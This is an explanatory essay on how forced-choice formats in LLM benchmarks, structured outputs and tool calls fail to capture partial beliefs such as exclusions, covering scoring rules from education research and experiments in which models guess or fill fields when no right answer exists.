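# Forced-choice answer formats and the beliefs they cannot express

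## What a forced choice leaves out

A forced-choice format accepts exactly one item from a fixed list. School examinations and driving tests use it, as do many tests of large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Software developers also use it when they want a model to fill in a form or call another program. The format suits respondents who have one answer in mind better than those who can only rule something out or narrow the list to two.

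Take a doctor's question: which of four drugs, A, B, C or D, caused a patient's rash? Assume that one of them did. A respondent's *belief state* is the way its confidence is spread over the four answers, and it could look like any of these:

| Belief state | A | B | C | D | Forced answer | Confidence in that answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaning | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 | A | 0.49 |
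| Two-way | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.02 | 0.02 | A | 0.49 |
| Exclusion only | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | B, C or D, arbitrarily | 0.33 |

The leaning state might come from general knowledge that A causes rashes more often than the other three drugs. The two-way state might come from a chart showing that the patient started A and B the day before the rash and had taken C and D for years. The exclusion-only state would fit a chart showing that the patient started A after the rash appeared, with no dates for the other drugs.

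The leaning and two-way states produce the same answer with the same confidence and, at one point per right answer, the same expected score. Anyone who sees only "A, 0.49" cannot tell them apart, yet they call for different treatment. Suppose the doctor rules out A. The other causes had a combined probability of 0.51 in both states. In the leaning state, B's probability rises to 0.17/0.51, or one third, and the doctor has no reason to prefer it to C or D. In the two-way state, B's probability rises to 0.47/0.51, or 92%.

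A forced choice captures the exclusion-only state less well. The respondent is 99% sure that A is not the cause but has no way to say so. They have no reason to favour any one of B, C and D, so something arbitrary, such as the order of the options, determines the answer. Asking for a confidence score as well barely helps, because "C, 0.33" also fits a respondent whose confidence in A, B, C and D is (0.22, 0.22, 0.33, 0.23) and who has not ruled out A.

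### Exclusion, disjunction and "I don't know"

Every number in the table is a *partial belief*, a degree of confidence short of certainty. An *exclusion*, or negative belief, is confidence that a given answer is wrong, without confidence in any one of the others. A *disjunctive belief* is confidence that the answer is one of several, such as "B or C", without confidence in which. The two-way respondent, for example, has 0.96 confidence in "A or B" but less than 0.5 in either drug alone.

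If exactly one listed answer is right, being 99% sure that it is not A is the same as being 99% sure that it is B, C or D. The two beliefs can differ when the list may be incomplete. If a fifth drug caused the rash, "not A" would be true and "B, C or D" would be false. When a complete list has only two options, ruling out one amounts to choosing the other, which is why yes/no questions hide the problem.

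*Abstention* means declining to answer. Test designers who dislike forced guesses often allow it by adding an *escape option*, a value that commits to no answer, such as "insufficient evidence" or "I don't know". This spares the respondent an arbitrary pick, but it does not record an exclusion or a disjunctive belief. A respondent who knows nothing, and so puts 0.25 on every drug, would choose "I don't know". So would the exclusion-only respondent, and the two-way respondent might too. If all three did, the doctor would not learn that one had ruled out A and another had narrowed the list to A and B.

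"None of the above" is also an escape option, but it claims that every listed answer is wrong. Models use it differently from "I don't know". *Jev in Medicine* (2026), an evaluation of a model called Jev, used a medical test that offers both. Jev chose "None of the above" on 62 of the 115 questions where that was correct, but "I don't know or cannot answer" on only 17 of the 162 questions where that was correct. Another 100 questions concerned an organ that does not exist. Jev admitted to not knowing on just 10 of them, rejected all the listed answers on 38, and picked an ordinary option on the other 52. Nobody had told Jev that some questions might be unanswerable. GPT-4o, an older model, recognised 3.7% of such questions with a plain prompt and about half with prompts that gave a warning, so a low rate of "I don't know" partly reflects the instructions.

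### Where the format occurs

Forced choice is most familiar from multiple-choice benchmarks, standard tests that researchers use to compare models. Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025), in *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, define a multiple-choice question as one with a "gold" answer and a set of distractors, which are plausible but wrong. One of their examples asks whether heat, light and sound are all forms of fuel, energy, matter or electricity. A model that could only rule out matter would have to guess among the other three. Balepur and colleagues put the multiple-choice share at 32% of the tasks in HELM, a widely used benchmark suite, and at 71% of those OpenAI reported for GPT-4, though these figures are a few years old. For comparison, they estimate that at most 7.2% of the queries in one collection of ChatGPT conversations asked the model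 to evaluate or compare given answers.

Some prompts explicitly require a single answer. One in *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) reads "Return exactly one token corresponding to one of the option labels shown above", where a token is the word or piece of a word that a model produces in one step. A prompt can impose the same restriction without listing options. One in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) requests one short answer to a factual question and adds "Do not explain or list guesses" and "Do not abstain", which rules out both "B or C" and "I don't know". Both papers are about abstention, though. The first uses its prompt as a baseline, and the second uses its prompt to generate candidate answers for a separate filter to accept or reject.

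The second setting is structured outputs, where the model returns data for a program to read. The developer writes a *schema*, a machine-readable description of the fields an output must contain and the values each may take. A *closed-vocabulary field*, or enum, accepts only values from a fixed list, so a required enum is in effect a multiple-choice question. In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) showed thirteen models a social-media post with 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but without the text of any reply, and asked how people were reacting. In prose, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 declined to characterise the reaction in 98% of trials, but it made up an answer in all 40 trials where it had to fill in a sentiment field. A free-text field lets a model say that information is missing. On support tickets with no transcript of the customer's call, GPT-5.5 wrote "no quote available" where the schema required a quotation,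 but still filled in the sentiment.

The format also appears in tool calls, where the model names a function and supplies its arguments, and software then runs the function. In Anthropic's developer guide *Tool use with Claude*, a weather function requires a location. If the user asks only "What's the weather?", the model may ask where the user is or fill in "New York, NY". The location is free text, so there is no fixed list, but the function still takes only one place and can't use "New York or Boston". A version of the function in Anthropic's *Define tools* does have a fixed list for the temperature unit, which must be celsius or fahrenheit. That argument is optional, so a model with no reason to choose either can leave it out.

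### Two ways to read an answer

A tester can take a model's answer from the text it writes or from the probabilities behind that text. At each step a language model computes a probability for every possible next token. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, give the example of a prompt that begins "New Orleans is in": a good model should assign a high probability to "Louisiana" and a low one to "banana". Testers of multiple-choice questions therefore end the prompt with "Answer:" and look up the scores of the four letters. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) calls this the standard protocol for several well-known benchmarks. The tester then rescales the scores so that the four probabilities add up to one. If *s* is the raw score of a letter, the rescaled probability of A is

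exp(*s*<sub>A</sub>) / [exp(*s*<sub>A</sub>) + exp(*s*<sub>B</sub>) + exp(*s*<sub>C</sub>) + exp(*s*<sub>D</sub>)].

Rescaling the probabilities of the listed options to sum to 1 hides how much probability the model gave to answers outside the list. Suppose a model gives the letters A to D probabilities of 0.10, 0.06, 0.02 and 0.02, and the other 0.80 goes to different openings such as "I" or "None". The rescaled figures are 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, which omit the 0.80. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026) therefore defines the result as a probability conditional on the listed options.

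*Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) describes a variant without answer letters, called cloze scoring, in which the tester appends each option to the question separately and scores it by its log-probability. Each prompt contains only one option, so the order of the options cannot affect the scores. Longer options tend to score lower because each extra token reduces the total, and testers often correct for this by averaging over tokens.

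Either method yields a number for every option, so a tester who kept all four could tell leaning from two-way. But testers usually report only the top answer and its probability. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026), for example, used the most probable option as the model's response and that option's probability as the model's confidence. Leaning and two-way would both be recorded as 0.49. Closed models may not provide probabilities, which is why *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) scored open-weight models by likelihood and closed ones by their generated text.

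A model's written answer can also differ from the option its token probabilities favor. *My Answer is C* (2024) compared the most probable first token with the written answer in models tuned for conversation and found mismatch rates of over 60%. Some mismatches have simple causes. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) gives the example "A possible answer could be C", where the first token, "A", is a valid option letter but not the model's answer. Current models may do much better on this. Still, a letter's probability is a prediction about the next token, and treating it as part of a belief state requires a further inference.

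However the tester obtains a confidence, the next step is to check its *calibration*, the agreement between stated confidence and the frequency of being right. When a well-calibrated model gives answers at 70% confidence, about 70% of them are correct. Good calibration does not restore the information that the format dropped, though. A model in the leaning state on half its questions and in the two-way state on the other half could be perfectly calibrated at 0.49, and its results would not show which state it was in on any given question.

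### What "belief" means for a model

Here, a belief is a pattern in a model's answers and internal states that predicts its behaviour, whether or not the model is conscious. This definition has a precedent in philosophy. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes the dispositionalist view, on which believing something means having a suitable set of dispositions across actual and possible circumstances. "Narrow" versions of this view leave out conscious experience.

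Herrmann and Levinstein would look for the pattern inside the model, in a representation that marks a sentence as true or false, or assigns it a level of confidence, and that the model uses to determine what it writes. They leave open whether LLMs have such a representation.

Smolin and Wilder (2026) studied models' behaviour in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They gave a range of models 16 differently framed questions and decisions about each of 500 cases in three domains, including kidney disease screening. For each case, they inferred a single hidden number from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked outcomes correctly about 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The predictions were much worse for weaker models.

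That is decent evidence that it is useful to describe strong models as having beliefs, at least in these domains. But every case involved a yes/no unknown, and one probability fully describes a belief about that. A belief about four options takes three probabilities, with the fourth fixed because they add up to one. A model could be coherent about yes/no questions and still be incoherent about beliefs like "B or C, but not A".

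### Why developers use forced choice

Forced-choice formats are popular partly because they are easy to grade. Balepur and colleagues trace multiple choice to a reading test that Frederick Kelly devised in Kansas in 1914 as an efficient measure of comprehension, and they attribute its later spread through schools to automatic scoring. The format is similarly convenient for testing language models because a short script can compare a letter with an answer key, whereas free text needs a person or another model to judge it. Usman's experiment, which studied the harm that required fields do, got its cleanest measurements from those fields. Code alone graded the structured answers, while the prose answers needed a model as judge and a second judge to check the first. The two judges agreed 93% of the time.

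Forced choice also makes results comparable, since every model faces the same options and gets one accuracy figure. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) calls this number-right scoring, which gives one point for each correct answer and none otherwise, and says it has survived because it is simple. According to the paper, this method cannot distinguish a lucky guess from knowledge and gives no credit for partial knowledge. The paper also separates the response mode, which is what the respondent may reply, from the scoring rule, which turns the reply into points. The distinction is useful because a better scoring rule can change how a model answers, but it cannot recover which options the model had ruled out if the response mode gave it no way to report them.

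In software, forced-choice formats are useful mainly because a program can parse the output. *Structured Outputs*, OpenAI's guide to its schema feature, says developers need not validate or retry badly formatted responses. A program that routes complaints by sentiment needs one predefined value, and handling "angry or worried" would require extra code. Often the task permits only one answer. If a function can look up only one city at a time, for example, it is sensible to pick the most likely city even if the belief behind that choice is weak. OpenAI's feature requires every field to be present, although a developer can allow null as a value. The guide also warns that the model will always try to follow the schema, so it may make up values when the input is unrelated to the fields. It suggests instructing the model to return empty values in that case.

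## What one answer can reveal in theory

A question with four options allows four single answers, but a respondent may have narrowed the options to any of 15 non-empty sets: four single options, six pairs, four triples and the full list. For example, "A or B" is a pair, and "not A" is a triple. Adding "I don't know" covers the full list at best, so the respondent still can't report any of the ten pairs and triples. Ten options form 1,023 non-empty sets but allow only ten single answers.

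Even the set of drugs a respondent considers possible leaves out some of what they believe. The leaning respondent favours A but has ruled nothing out, so their set is the full list, the same as for someone who knows nothing.

Even when a format allows richer answers, a respondent who wants a high score will give whichever answer they expect to earn the most points, which may not match what they believe. In *A Logical Analysis of Guessing*, a report for the US Air Force, Massengill and Shuford (1966) imagined a student asking a mathematician which reply has the highest expected score, given the student's confidence in each option and the scoring rule. A tester can work backwards from a reply to the beliefs that would make it the best choice, but cannot distinguish between beliefs that share the same best reply.

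### Six scoring rules

*Check The Scoreboard* takes the six rules below, among others, from education research. Here *n* is the number of options, which is four in the rash example.

- Number-right scoring is the usual one point per right answer.
- Negative marking gives one point for the right answer, takes away 1/(*n* − 1) for a wrong one, and gives zero for abstaining. With four options, a wrong answer costs a third of a point.
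- Confidence marking asks for one answer and a confidence level. Low confidence earns 1 if right and 0 if wrong, medium earns 2 or −2, and high earns 3 or −6.
- Elimination scoring asks which options are wrong. The score is the share of the wrong options that the respondent strikes out, or zero if they strike out the right one.
- Elimination with penalty gives 1/(*n* − 1) for each wrong option struck out and −1 for striking out the right one.
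- A probability report gives a number for every option. The Brier rule, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, adds up the squared differences between those numbers and the truth, counting the right option as 1 and the others as 0. Lower is better.

The table gives the best reply for each belief state and the score the respondent should expect. The rules use different scales, so scores can be compared along a row but not down a column.

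| Rule | Leaning (0.49, 0.17, 0.17, 0.17) | Two-way (0.49, 0.47, 0.02, 0.02) | Exclusion only (0.01, 0.33, 0.33, 0.33) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number-right | A: 0.49 | A: 0.49 | B, C or D: 0.33 |
| Negative marking | A: 0.32 | A: 0.32 | B, C or D: 0.11 |
| Confidence marking | A, low: 0.49 | A, low: 0.49 | B, C or D, low: 0.33 |
| Elimination | Strike B, C and D: 0.49 | Strike C and D: 0.64 | Strike A and one other: 0.44 |
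| Elimination with penalty | Strike B, C and D: 0.32 | Strike C and D: 0.61 | Strike A: 0.32 |
| Probability report (Brier, lower is better) | The four true figures: 0.67 | The four true figures: 0.54 | The four true figures: 0.67 |

### Rules that ask for one option

Let *p* be the respondent's confidence in the option they pick. Number-right scoring then has an expected score of *p*, and negative marking has

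*p* − (1 − *p*)/(*n* − 1) = (*np* − 1)/(*n* − 1).

Under confidence marking, the expected scores for low, medium and high confidence are *p*, 4*p* − 2 and 9*p* − 6. Medium has a higher expected score than low when *p* is above two thirds, and high has a higher expected score than medium when *p* is above 0.8. For all three respondents, *p* is below two thirds, so they should all choose low.

The only part of the belief state in each of these formulas is *p*. Leaning and two-way have the same *p*, so they produce the same reply and the same expected score under all three rules. Changing the number of points would not distinguish them. As long as the respondent names one option and the score depends only on whether that option was right, how the remaining confidence is spread makes no difference.

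A tester could avoid this problem by adding sets to the list, so that "B or C" was itself an option. Lambert and Shoham (2009) worked out when payments can induce a truthful choice of one item from a fixed list, so picking one item need not be a problem in itself. But a list of every set would need 15 entries for four drugs and over a thousand for ten.

Testers introduced negative marking to discourage guessing. It makes a blind guess worth nothing on average, but it never makes abstaining strictly better than choosing the most probable option. The probabilities of the *n* options add up to one, so the most probable option has a probability of at least 1/*n*, and choosing it gives an expected score of at least zero. The exclusion-only respondent gains 0.11 points on average by picking B, C or D arbitrarily. Massengill and Shuford also found that skipping ties with answering only when all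 the options are equally likely, and that even then a respondent may still answer.

This depends on the list containing the right answer. If a fifth, unlisted drug had a probability of 0.4 and the four listed drugs had 0.15 each, picking any listed drug would lose 0.13 points on average, so abstaining would be better.

A defender of forced choice could say that tests contain many questions, so luck averages out and total scores still rank people by what they know. Luck does average out, but different kinds of knowledge remain mixed together. Massengill and Shuford give the expected number of right answers as

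*K*<sub>1</sub> + *K*<sub>2</sub>/2 + *K*<sub>3</sub>/3 + …,

where *K*<sub>1</sub> counts the questions on which the right answer is the respondent's clear favourite, *K*<sub>2</sub> those on which it ties with one other option, and so on. Imagine a test of 20 four-option questions. One person knows ten answers and is firmly mistaken about the other ten, while another has narrowed every question to two equally likely options. Both should expect ten right answers. The usual correction for guessing subtracts a third of the wrong answers from the right ones and credits each of them with knowing 6.7 answers. The true figures are ten and zero. The correction assumes that people either know an answer or guess blindly, and neither assumption holds here.

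### Striking out wrong answers

The psychologist Clyde Coombs wanted to record exclusions directly. In 1953 he observed that people taking tests often feel sure that some answers are wrong and then guess among the rest. He recommended that test takers "cross out all the alternatives which they consider wrong" (quoted in Shah, Zhou and Peres, 2015, *Approval Voting and Incentives in Crowdsourcing*). Coombs, Milholland and Womer tried this in 1956 and concluded that partial information influenced people's answers to multiple-choice questions.

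This works only with the right scoring rule. Under plain elimination scoring, a respondent who strikes out *k* of the four options earns *k*/3 points if the right one survives. If the exclusion-only respondent strikes out only A, they expect 1/3 × 0.99 = 0.33 points. Striking out B as well raises this to 2/3 × 0.66 = 0.44, even though they think B has a one-in-three chance of being the cause. The doctor would then think the respondent had ruled out two drugs when they had ruled out only one. Someone who knows nothing also does best by striking out two options, which earns an expected 0.33 points, compared with 0.25 for striking out one. A respondent who crosses out two drugs may therefore have good grounds for believing "A or B", may have ruled out only one drug, or may know nothing.

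The penalty version fixes this by making each option a separate decision. Striking out an option with probability *p* has an expected value of

(1 − *p*)/(*n* − 1) − *p* = (1 − *np*)/(*n* − 1),

which is positive exactly when *p* is below 1/*n*. The best policy is to strike out every option below 25% and leave the rest. Now the exclusion-only respondent strikes out A alone, the two-way respondent strikes out C and D, and the leaning respondent strikes out B, C and D, so all three give different replies. This is the scoring that Massengill and Shuford attribute to Coombs, Milholland and Womer, apart from a change of scale.

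It still exaggerates the leaning respondent's belief. They have crossed out three drugs that they consider 17% likely each, so their answer sheet matches that of someone certain of A. A tester who wants only firm exclusions can raise the penalty. If a correct strike adds *r* points and a mistaken one subtracts *c*, striking an option raises the expected score when its probability *p* of being correct is below *r*/(*r* + *c*), so a 5% cutoff needs a penalty 19 times the reward. The leaning respondent would then strike out nothing, while the other two would answer as before. But the leaning respondent would now look like someone who knows nothing, because a single cutoff shows only whether each option's probability is above or below it.

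The cutoff cannot be zero. Shah and colleagues proved that no payment rule can always make it strictly best to select exactly the options a person thinks have any chance. If the person gives an option zero probability, leaving it out must pay strictly more than including it. That difference is a fixed amount, so leaving the option out must still pay more when its probability is tiny but not zero.

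Shah and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that people's beliefs are coarse, so that any option a person takes seriously has a probability above some known level. Their rule starts with a full bonus, cuts it by a fixed percentage for every wrong option selected, and pays nothing if the right option is missing. With a 5% cut and a single question, the leaning respondent should select all four drugs, the two-way respondent A and B, and the exclusion-only respondent B, C and D. These sets represent the three belief states about as faithfully as a set can.

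### Reporting a probability for every option

In 1965, the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti argued for measuring confidence directly. *Objective Assessment of Subjectivity* (Leclercq and Poumay, 2004) quotes his claim: "Partial knowledge exists. To detect it is necessary and feasible". As *Alternative Response and Scoring Methods for Multiple-Choice Items* (Poizner, Nicewander and Gettys, 1978) describes his view, a tester should find out how much confidence the person has in each option rather than try to draw a line between knowing and guessing.

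Poizner and colleagues explain that if such a report is scored by the probability it gives the right answer, the best strategy is to put 100% on the favourite. The report then contains no more information than a forced choice. A two-way respondent would expect 0.49² + 0.47² + 0.02² + 0.02² = 0.46 points for answering honestly, but 0.49 for claiming to be certain of A.

The Brier rule removes that temptation. Suppose the respondent's true probabilities are *p*<sub>i</sub> and they report *q*<sub>i</sub>. If option *j* turns out to be right, the loss is Σ*q*<sub>i</sub>² − 2*q*<sub>j</sub> + 1. Averaging over the respondent's own beliefs about *j* gives

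Σ(*q*<sub>i</sub> − *p*<sub>i</sub>)² + 1 − Σ*p*<sub>i</sub>².

Only the first sum depends on the report, and it is zero only when every *q*<sub>i</sub> equals *p*<sub>i</sub>, so honest reporting is the only optimal strategy. Massengill and Shuford likewise concluded that, of the procedures they compared, only those that asked for probabilities could reliably distinguish guessing from other states of knowledge.

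The leaning and exclusion-only respondents give completely different replies, but they have the same expected Brier loss, 0.6732, and the same expected score under elimination with penalty. The tester therefore has to keep the reports as well as the scores to see the difference.

A simpler design asks for one answer and the probability that it is right, and rewards both. Pęski and Stewart (2025) point out in *Nondistortionary Belief Elicitation* that an exclusion-only respondent can then earn more by choosing an answer they believe is wrong. The respondent can choose A on purpose and report almost no confidence in it, which is an excellent forecast. Suppose a right answer earns one point, and the confidence report earns two points minus twice its squared error. Choosing B and honestly reporting 0.33 earns 1.89 points on average, while choosing A and reporting 0.01 earns 1.99. If the reward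 for the confidence report were small enough, choosing B would earn more.

Pęski and Stewart avoid this problem with a version of the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism, an older method from economics. The respondent chooses an answer and reports a probability *r* that it is right, and the tester draws a random number *u* between 0 and 1. If *u* is above *r*, the respondent wins a prize with probability *u*. Otherwise they win it if their answer is right. If the respondent believes their answer is right with probability *p*, their chance of winning is (1 − *r*²)/2 + *rp*, which peaks at (1 + *p*²)/2 when *r* = *p*. That peak rises with *p*, so the respondent has no reason to choose a bad answer. But the method yields only one number about one option, so it cannot distinguish leaning from two-way.

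*How to Ask for Belief Statistics Without Distortion?* (2026) proposes asking about every option and adding up the squared errors, so that the reward does not depend on which one the respondent chose. If the question about each option is "how likely is this to be right?", the sum is the Brier rule. Asking about all four drugs therefore both recovers the missing information and removes the trap.

The main objection to probability reports is that people may misunderstand the instructions or the scoring, and those errors could outweigh the extra information. Poizner and colleagues tested this with 507 psychology students and questions on obscure topics such as Kentucky rifles. Each student got a fact sheet that ruled out one, two, three or four of the five options, so the experimenters knew what partial knowledge each student had. Probability reports gave more reliable scores than ordinary marking,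 and so did a simpler method in which students ranked the options. But ranking loses some information, because a leaning respondent has to put B, C and D in an arbitrary order and a third of the time will place B second, as the two-way respondent might.

People also cannot report probabilities very finely. Leclercq and Poumay found that untrained adults could reliably distinguish only about seven levels of certainty, and they gave their own students six, from 0% to 100% in steps of 20. Six levels would be enough to distinguish the two states in the rash question, since to the nearest step the leaning state is 40, 20, 20, 20 and the two-way state is 40, 40, 0, 0.

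### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Most benchmarks for language models grade each answer as right or wrong and count "I don't know" as wrong. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a *Nature* paper from researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue that this grading encourages models to state plausible falsehoods. Theirs is the best-known recent argument about scoring rules for language models, and it covers free-text questions as well as multiple choice.

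Kalai and colleagues represent the model's uncertainty as a probability distribution over possible answer keys. Abstaining scores zero under every key. Each key accepts at least one answer, and there are finitely many answers, so at least one of them must have some chance of being right. That answer's expected score is above zero, so abstaining is never the best reply, however great the uncertainty. For example, a random guess at a stranger's birthday has an expected score of about 1/365, compared with zero for abstaining.

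According to Kalai and colleagues, developers use benchmark scores when they choose data, architectures and training methods, so the scores make models more likely to guess even if no model ever calculates how many points an answer would earn.

There is good evidence that evaluations rarely reward models for expressing uncertainty. A review of ten evaluations featured on influential leaderboards found that only one gave any credit for it, and only a little. The evidence that this grading affects how developers build models is weaker. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right, 20.8% wrong and declined to answer the rest. Accuracy ranks o4-mini higher even though it made more than three times as many errors. This shows that accuracy can favour a model that is worse for many purposes, but not that developers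 choose models by accuracy. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini after o4-mini despite its lower score.

Their remedy is to penalise errors and to say so in the question. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one costs *L* and abstaining earns 0, answering is worthwhile when

*p* − *L*(1 − *p*) > 0, or *p* > *L*/(1 + *L*).

To make a model answer only when its confidence is above a target *t*, the tester solves *L*/(1 + *L*) = *t*, which gives *L* = *t*/(1 − *t*). The penalty is 1 for a 50% target, 3 for a 75% target and 9 for a 90% target. Awarding *t* points for abstaining, with no penalty for errors, creates the same incentive. Ordinary negative marking sets *L* = 1/(*n* − 1), which makes the target 1/*n*, so abstaining is never strictly better.

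Massengill and Shuford had already analysed a rule that gives more than half a point for skipping a question. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that error penalties are an established idea. They add the "open rubric", a question to the model that includes the tester's rules for scoring errors and abstentions.

The remedy gives respondents a reason to abstain but no way to report that they have ruled out an option. At a 50% target, all three respondents in the rash example should say "I don't know", including the one who has ruled out A. At a 40% target, the leaning and two-way respondents should both answer A, and the exclusion-only respondent should still abstain. No target separates the leaning respondent from the two-way respondent, because the decision depends only on *p*. Kalai and colleagues call their split into correct, incorrect and abstaining deliberately simple, and they would like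 evaluations to handle phrases such as "I would guess". Another extension would be to combine an error penalty with elimination, as Coombs, Milholland and Womer did.

Kalai and colleagues themselves raise the objection that people rarely tell a chatbot how confident it should be before answering. A test with unstated penalties is closer to normal use and could check whether a model recognises which mistakes are serious. But the tester would have to decide how serious each mistake is, and a model that guessed the tester's values wrongly would lose points even if it judged its own confidence well. Stating the penalty separates those two abilities but makes the test less realistic.

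OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the research, states that accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions are unanswerable. This answers another objection, that better models will know the answers. In the rash example, if the patient's chart has no dates for B, C and D, a more capable model may still be able to say only "not A".

### Whether models respond to stated incentives

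All these derivations assume a respondent who knows how confident they are and tries to maximise their score. A language model taking a test reads a prompt that describes the points but never receives them, and theory cannot show whether the description will change its answers.

There is reason for doubt. An earlier version of the *Nature* paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, describes asking an open-source model for Adam Kalai's birthday and telling it to respond only if it knew. The model gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

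Kalai and colleagues later tested stated incentives more systematically. They gave the SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, all since superseded, with confidence targets of 0, 50%, 75% and 90%. The models abstained more as the target rose. But at the 75% and 90% targets, which carried penalties of 3 and 9 for a wrong answer, all four finished with negative scores and would have done better by never answering. The scores alone don't show whether the models misjudged their own confidence or judged it well but failed to act on it.

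In one procedure, GPT-5 answered each question twice and abstained if its two answers disagreed. With a stated penalty of 1, this raised its average score from 0.18 to 0.30. When the prompt did not mention scoring and the tester counted only right answers, the same procedure lowered its score from 0.49 to 0.42, as expected from the argument about right-or-wrong grading.

How to interpret abstention rates also depends on the scoring rule. *Check The Scoreboard*, which compared 31 models, found that GPT-5 models rarely abstained under negative marking. This isn't evidence of overconfidence, since a rational respondent would never need to abstain under that rule. The theoretical prediction for elimination with penalty is more demanding. A model should strike out every option it considers less than 25% likely and no others, but experiments are needed to show whether any model does.

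## Tests that remove the right answer or add "none of the above"

Suppose a tester takes the rash question, deletes drug A and prints "none of the above" in its place. The leaning respondent, who gave A 0.49 and every other drug 0.17, now has to judge whether the right drug is missing. Let *r* be the chance that the tester deleted the right option and not one of the three wrong ones. "None of the above" is a better choice than B when

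0.49*r* > 0.17(1 − *r*)/3,

which holds whenever *r* is above about 10%. If the tester deletes an option at random, *r* is 25%, and "none of the above" simply takes over the confidence that A had. A consistent respondent would therefore expect to lose no marks, provided they could think of A without seeing it. Language models lose a lot of marks.

### Replacing the right answer

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, tested 28 models on MMLU, a benchmark of about 14,000 four-option questions in 57 subjects. They first dropped questions where replacing an option with "none of the above" would make no sense. For example, if a question asks for the name of a developed unborn animal and the tester deletes "a fetus", "an embryo" becomes a fair answer. They then tested three versions of the remaining questions and let the models reason before answering. Average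 accuracy was 74% on the original questions, 67% when "none of the above" replaced a wrong option, and 35% when it replaced the right one.

Tam and colleagues describe the typical drop as 30 to 50%. Among models that scored above 50% on the original questions, the drop ranged from 25 percentage points for DeepSeek-V3 to 60 for Claude 3 Haiku. People also find such questions harder. In a classroom experiment that Tam and colleagues cite, students' accuracy fell from 61% to 42% when "none of the above" was correct.

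GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell from 89% to 49%, but the probability it gave to its chosen letter fell by only 0.03 on average. The comparison is loose because the model reasoned before answering in the accuracy test but answered immediately in the confidence test. Still, a tester who saw only the confidence scores would have had little warning that the right answer was missing. Kadavath and colleagues reported in 2022 that a "none of the above" option harmed calibration as well as accuracy.

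*WiCkeD* (Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe, 2025) deleted options at random, the design in which a consistent respondent loses no accuracy. It tested 18 open-weight models on five random versions of each of six benchmarks. Average accuracy fell from 71% to 59%, and every model lost between 7 and 20 points. Only a quarter of four-option questions lose the right answer under this procedure, so accuracy on that quarter probably fell much more. The procedure leaves questions that ask for the best of several acceptable answers unchanged, including about a fifth of MMLU.

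Lucky guesses could explain part of these drops, since a model that guessed right the first time has no basis for choosing "none of the above" later. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option*, controlled for this by keeping only the questions that a model answered correctly in every order of the options. When they replaced the right answer, GPT-4o chose "none of the above" about 60% of the time, and the other six models chose it at most 44% of the time.

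### No right answer and no exit

In *Wait, that's not an option*, Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues (2025) gave models two wrong answers, with no "none of the above" option, and the instruction "Respond solely with A or B". One question was 0 + 0, with 1 and 4 as the options. A model passed if it pointed out that neither option was right or gave the correct answer anyway. In a control version, one of the two options was correct.

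On arithmetic, GPT-4o scored 100% in the control and 0% when both options were wrong. It would be unreasonable to conclude that GPT-4o believed 0 + 0 = 1. These results are the clearest evidence that a model's forced answer can differ from what it believes.

Góral and colleagues also compared stages of training. A *base model* has only learned to predict text. Developers then tune it to follow instructions, often with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards replies that people prefer. The table gives arithmetic scores in percent. The warning was that the answer might not be among the options.

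| Model | Stage | Control | Both wrong, no warning | Both wrong, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Math-7B | Base | 100 | 99 | 100 |
| Qwen2-Math-7B | RLHF | 89 | 16 | 53 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Base | 100 | 41 | 49 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Tuned | 95 | 0 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Base | 100 | 80 | 91 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Tuned | 95 | 39 | 88 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | Base | 100 | 92 | 99 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | Instruction-tuned | 86 | 12 | 30 |
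| DeepSeekMath-7B | RLHF | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Tuned models usually picked an invalid option more often than their base versions did. But the RLHF version of DeepSeekMath never did, so tuning doesn't always have this effect. On MMLU questions, the base version of Qwen2.5-14B did no better than the tuned one. The base models' high scores may also be partly due to following instructions less well, since a model that ignores "solely A or B" and writes "0" passes the test without having evaluated the options.

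The results depend heavily on the prompt. Llama 3.1-405B rejected both options 43% of the time with the original wording but 80% on average across six similar wordings. Letting models reason first also raised scores sharply. People also choose an option when none is right, though less often than models. Of 50 volunteers who answered 27 ordinary questions and three with no right answer, 14 caught none of the three, and on average the volunteers caught two.

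### Why accuracy falls

When the right answer is removed, a model might fail to choose "none of the above" because the phrase is unfamiliar, because it tends to pick one of the specific answers listed, or because it never ruled out the wrong ones.

The wording of the option explains little of the drop in accuracy. Tam and colleagues tried four phrasings on three models. "Answer not found" did worst, with Llama 8B scoring 13%, against 32% with "none of the above". No phrasing brought any model above 50%, though GPT-4o mini had scored 89% on the original questions. Worked examples did not solve the problem either. Elhady and colleagues gave their models five, usually including one where "none of the above" was right. Wang and colleagues did something similar, which raised GPT-4o only from about 60% to 68%. Góral and colleagues had models choose between 1 and 4, so their test involved no unfamiliar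 phrase.

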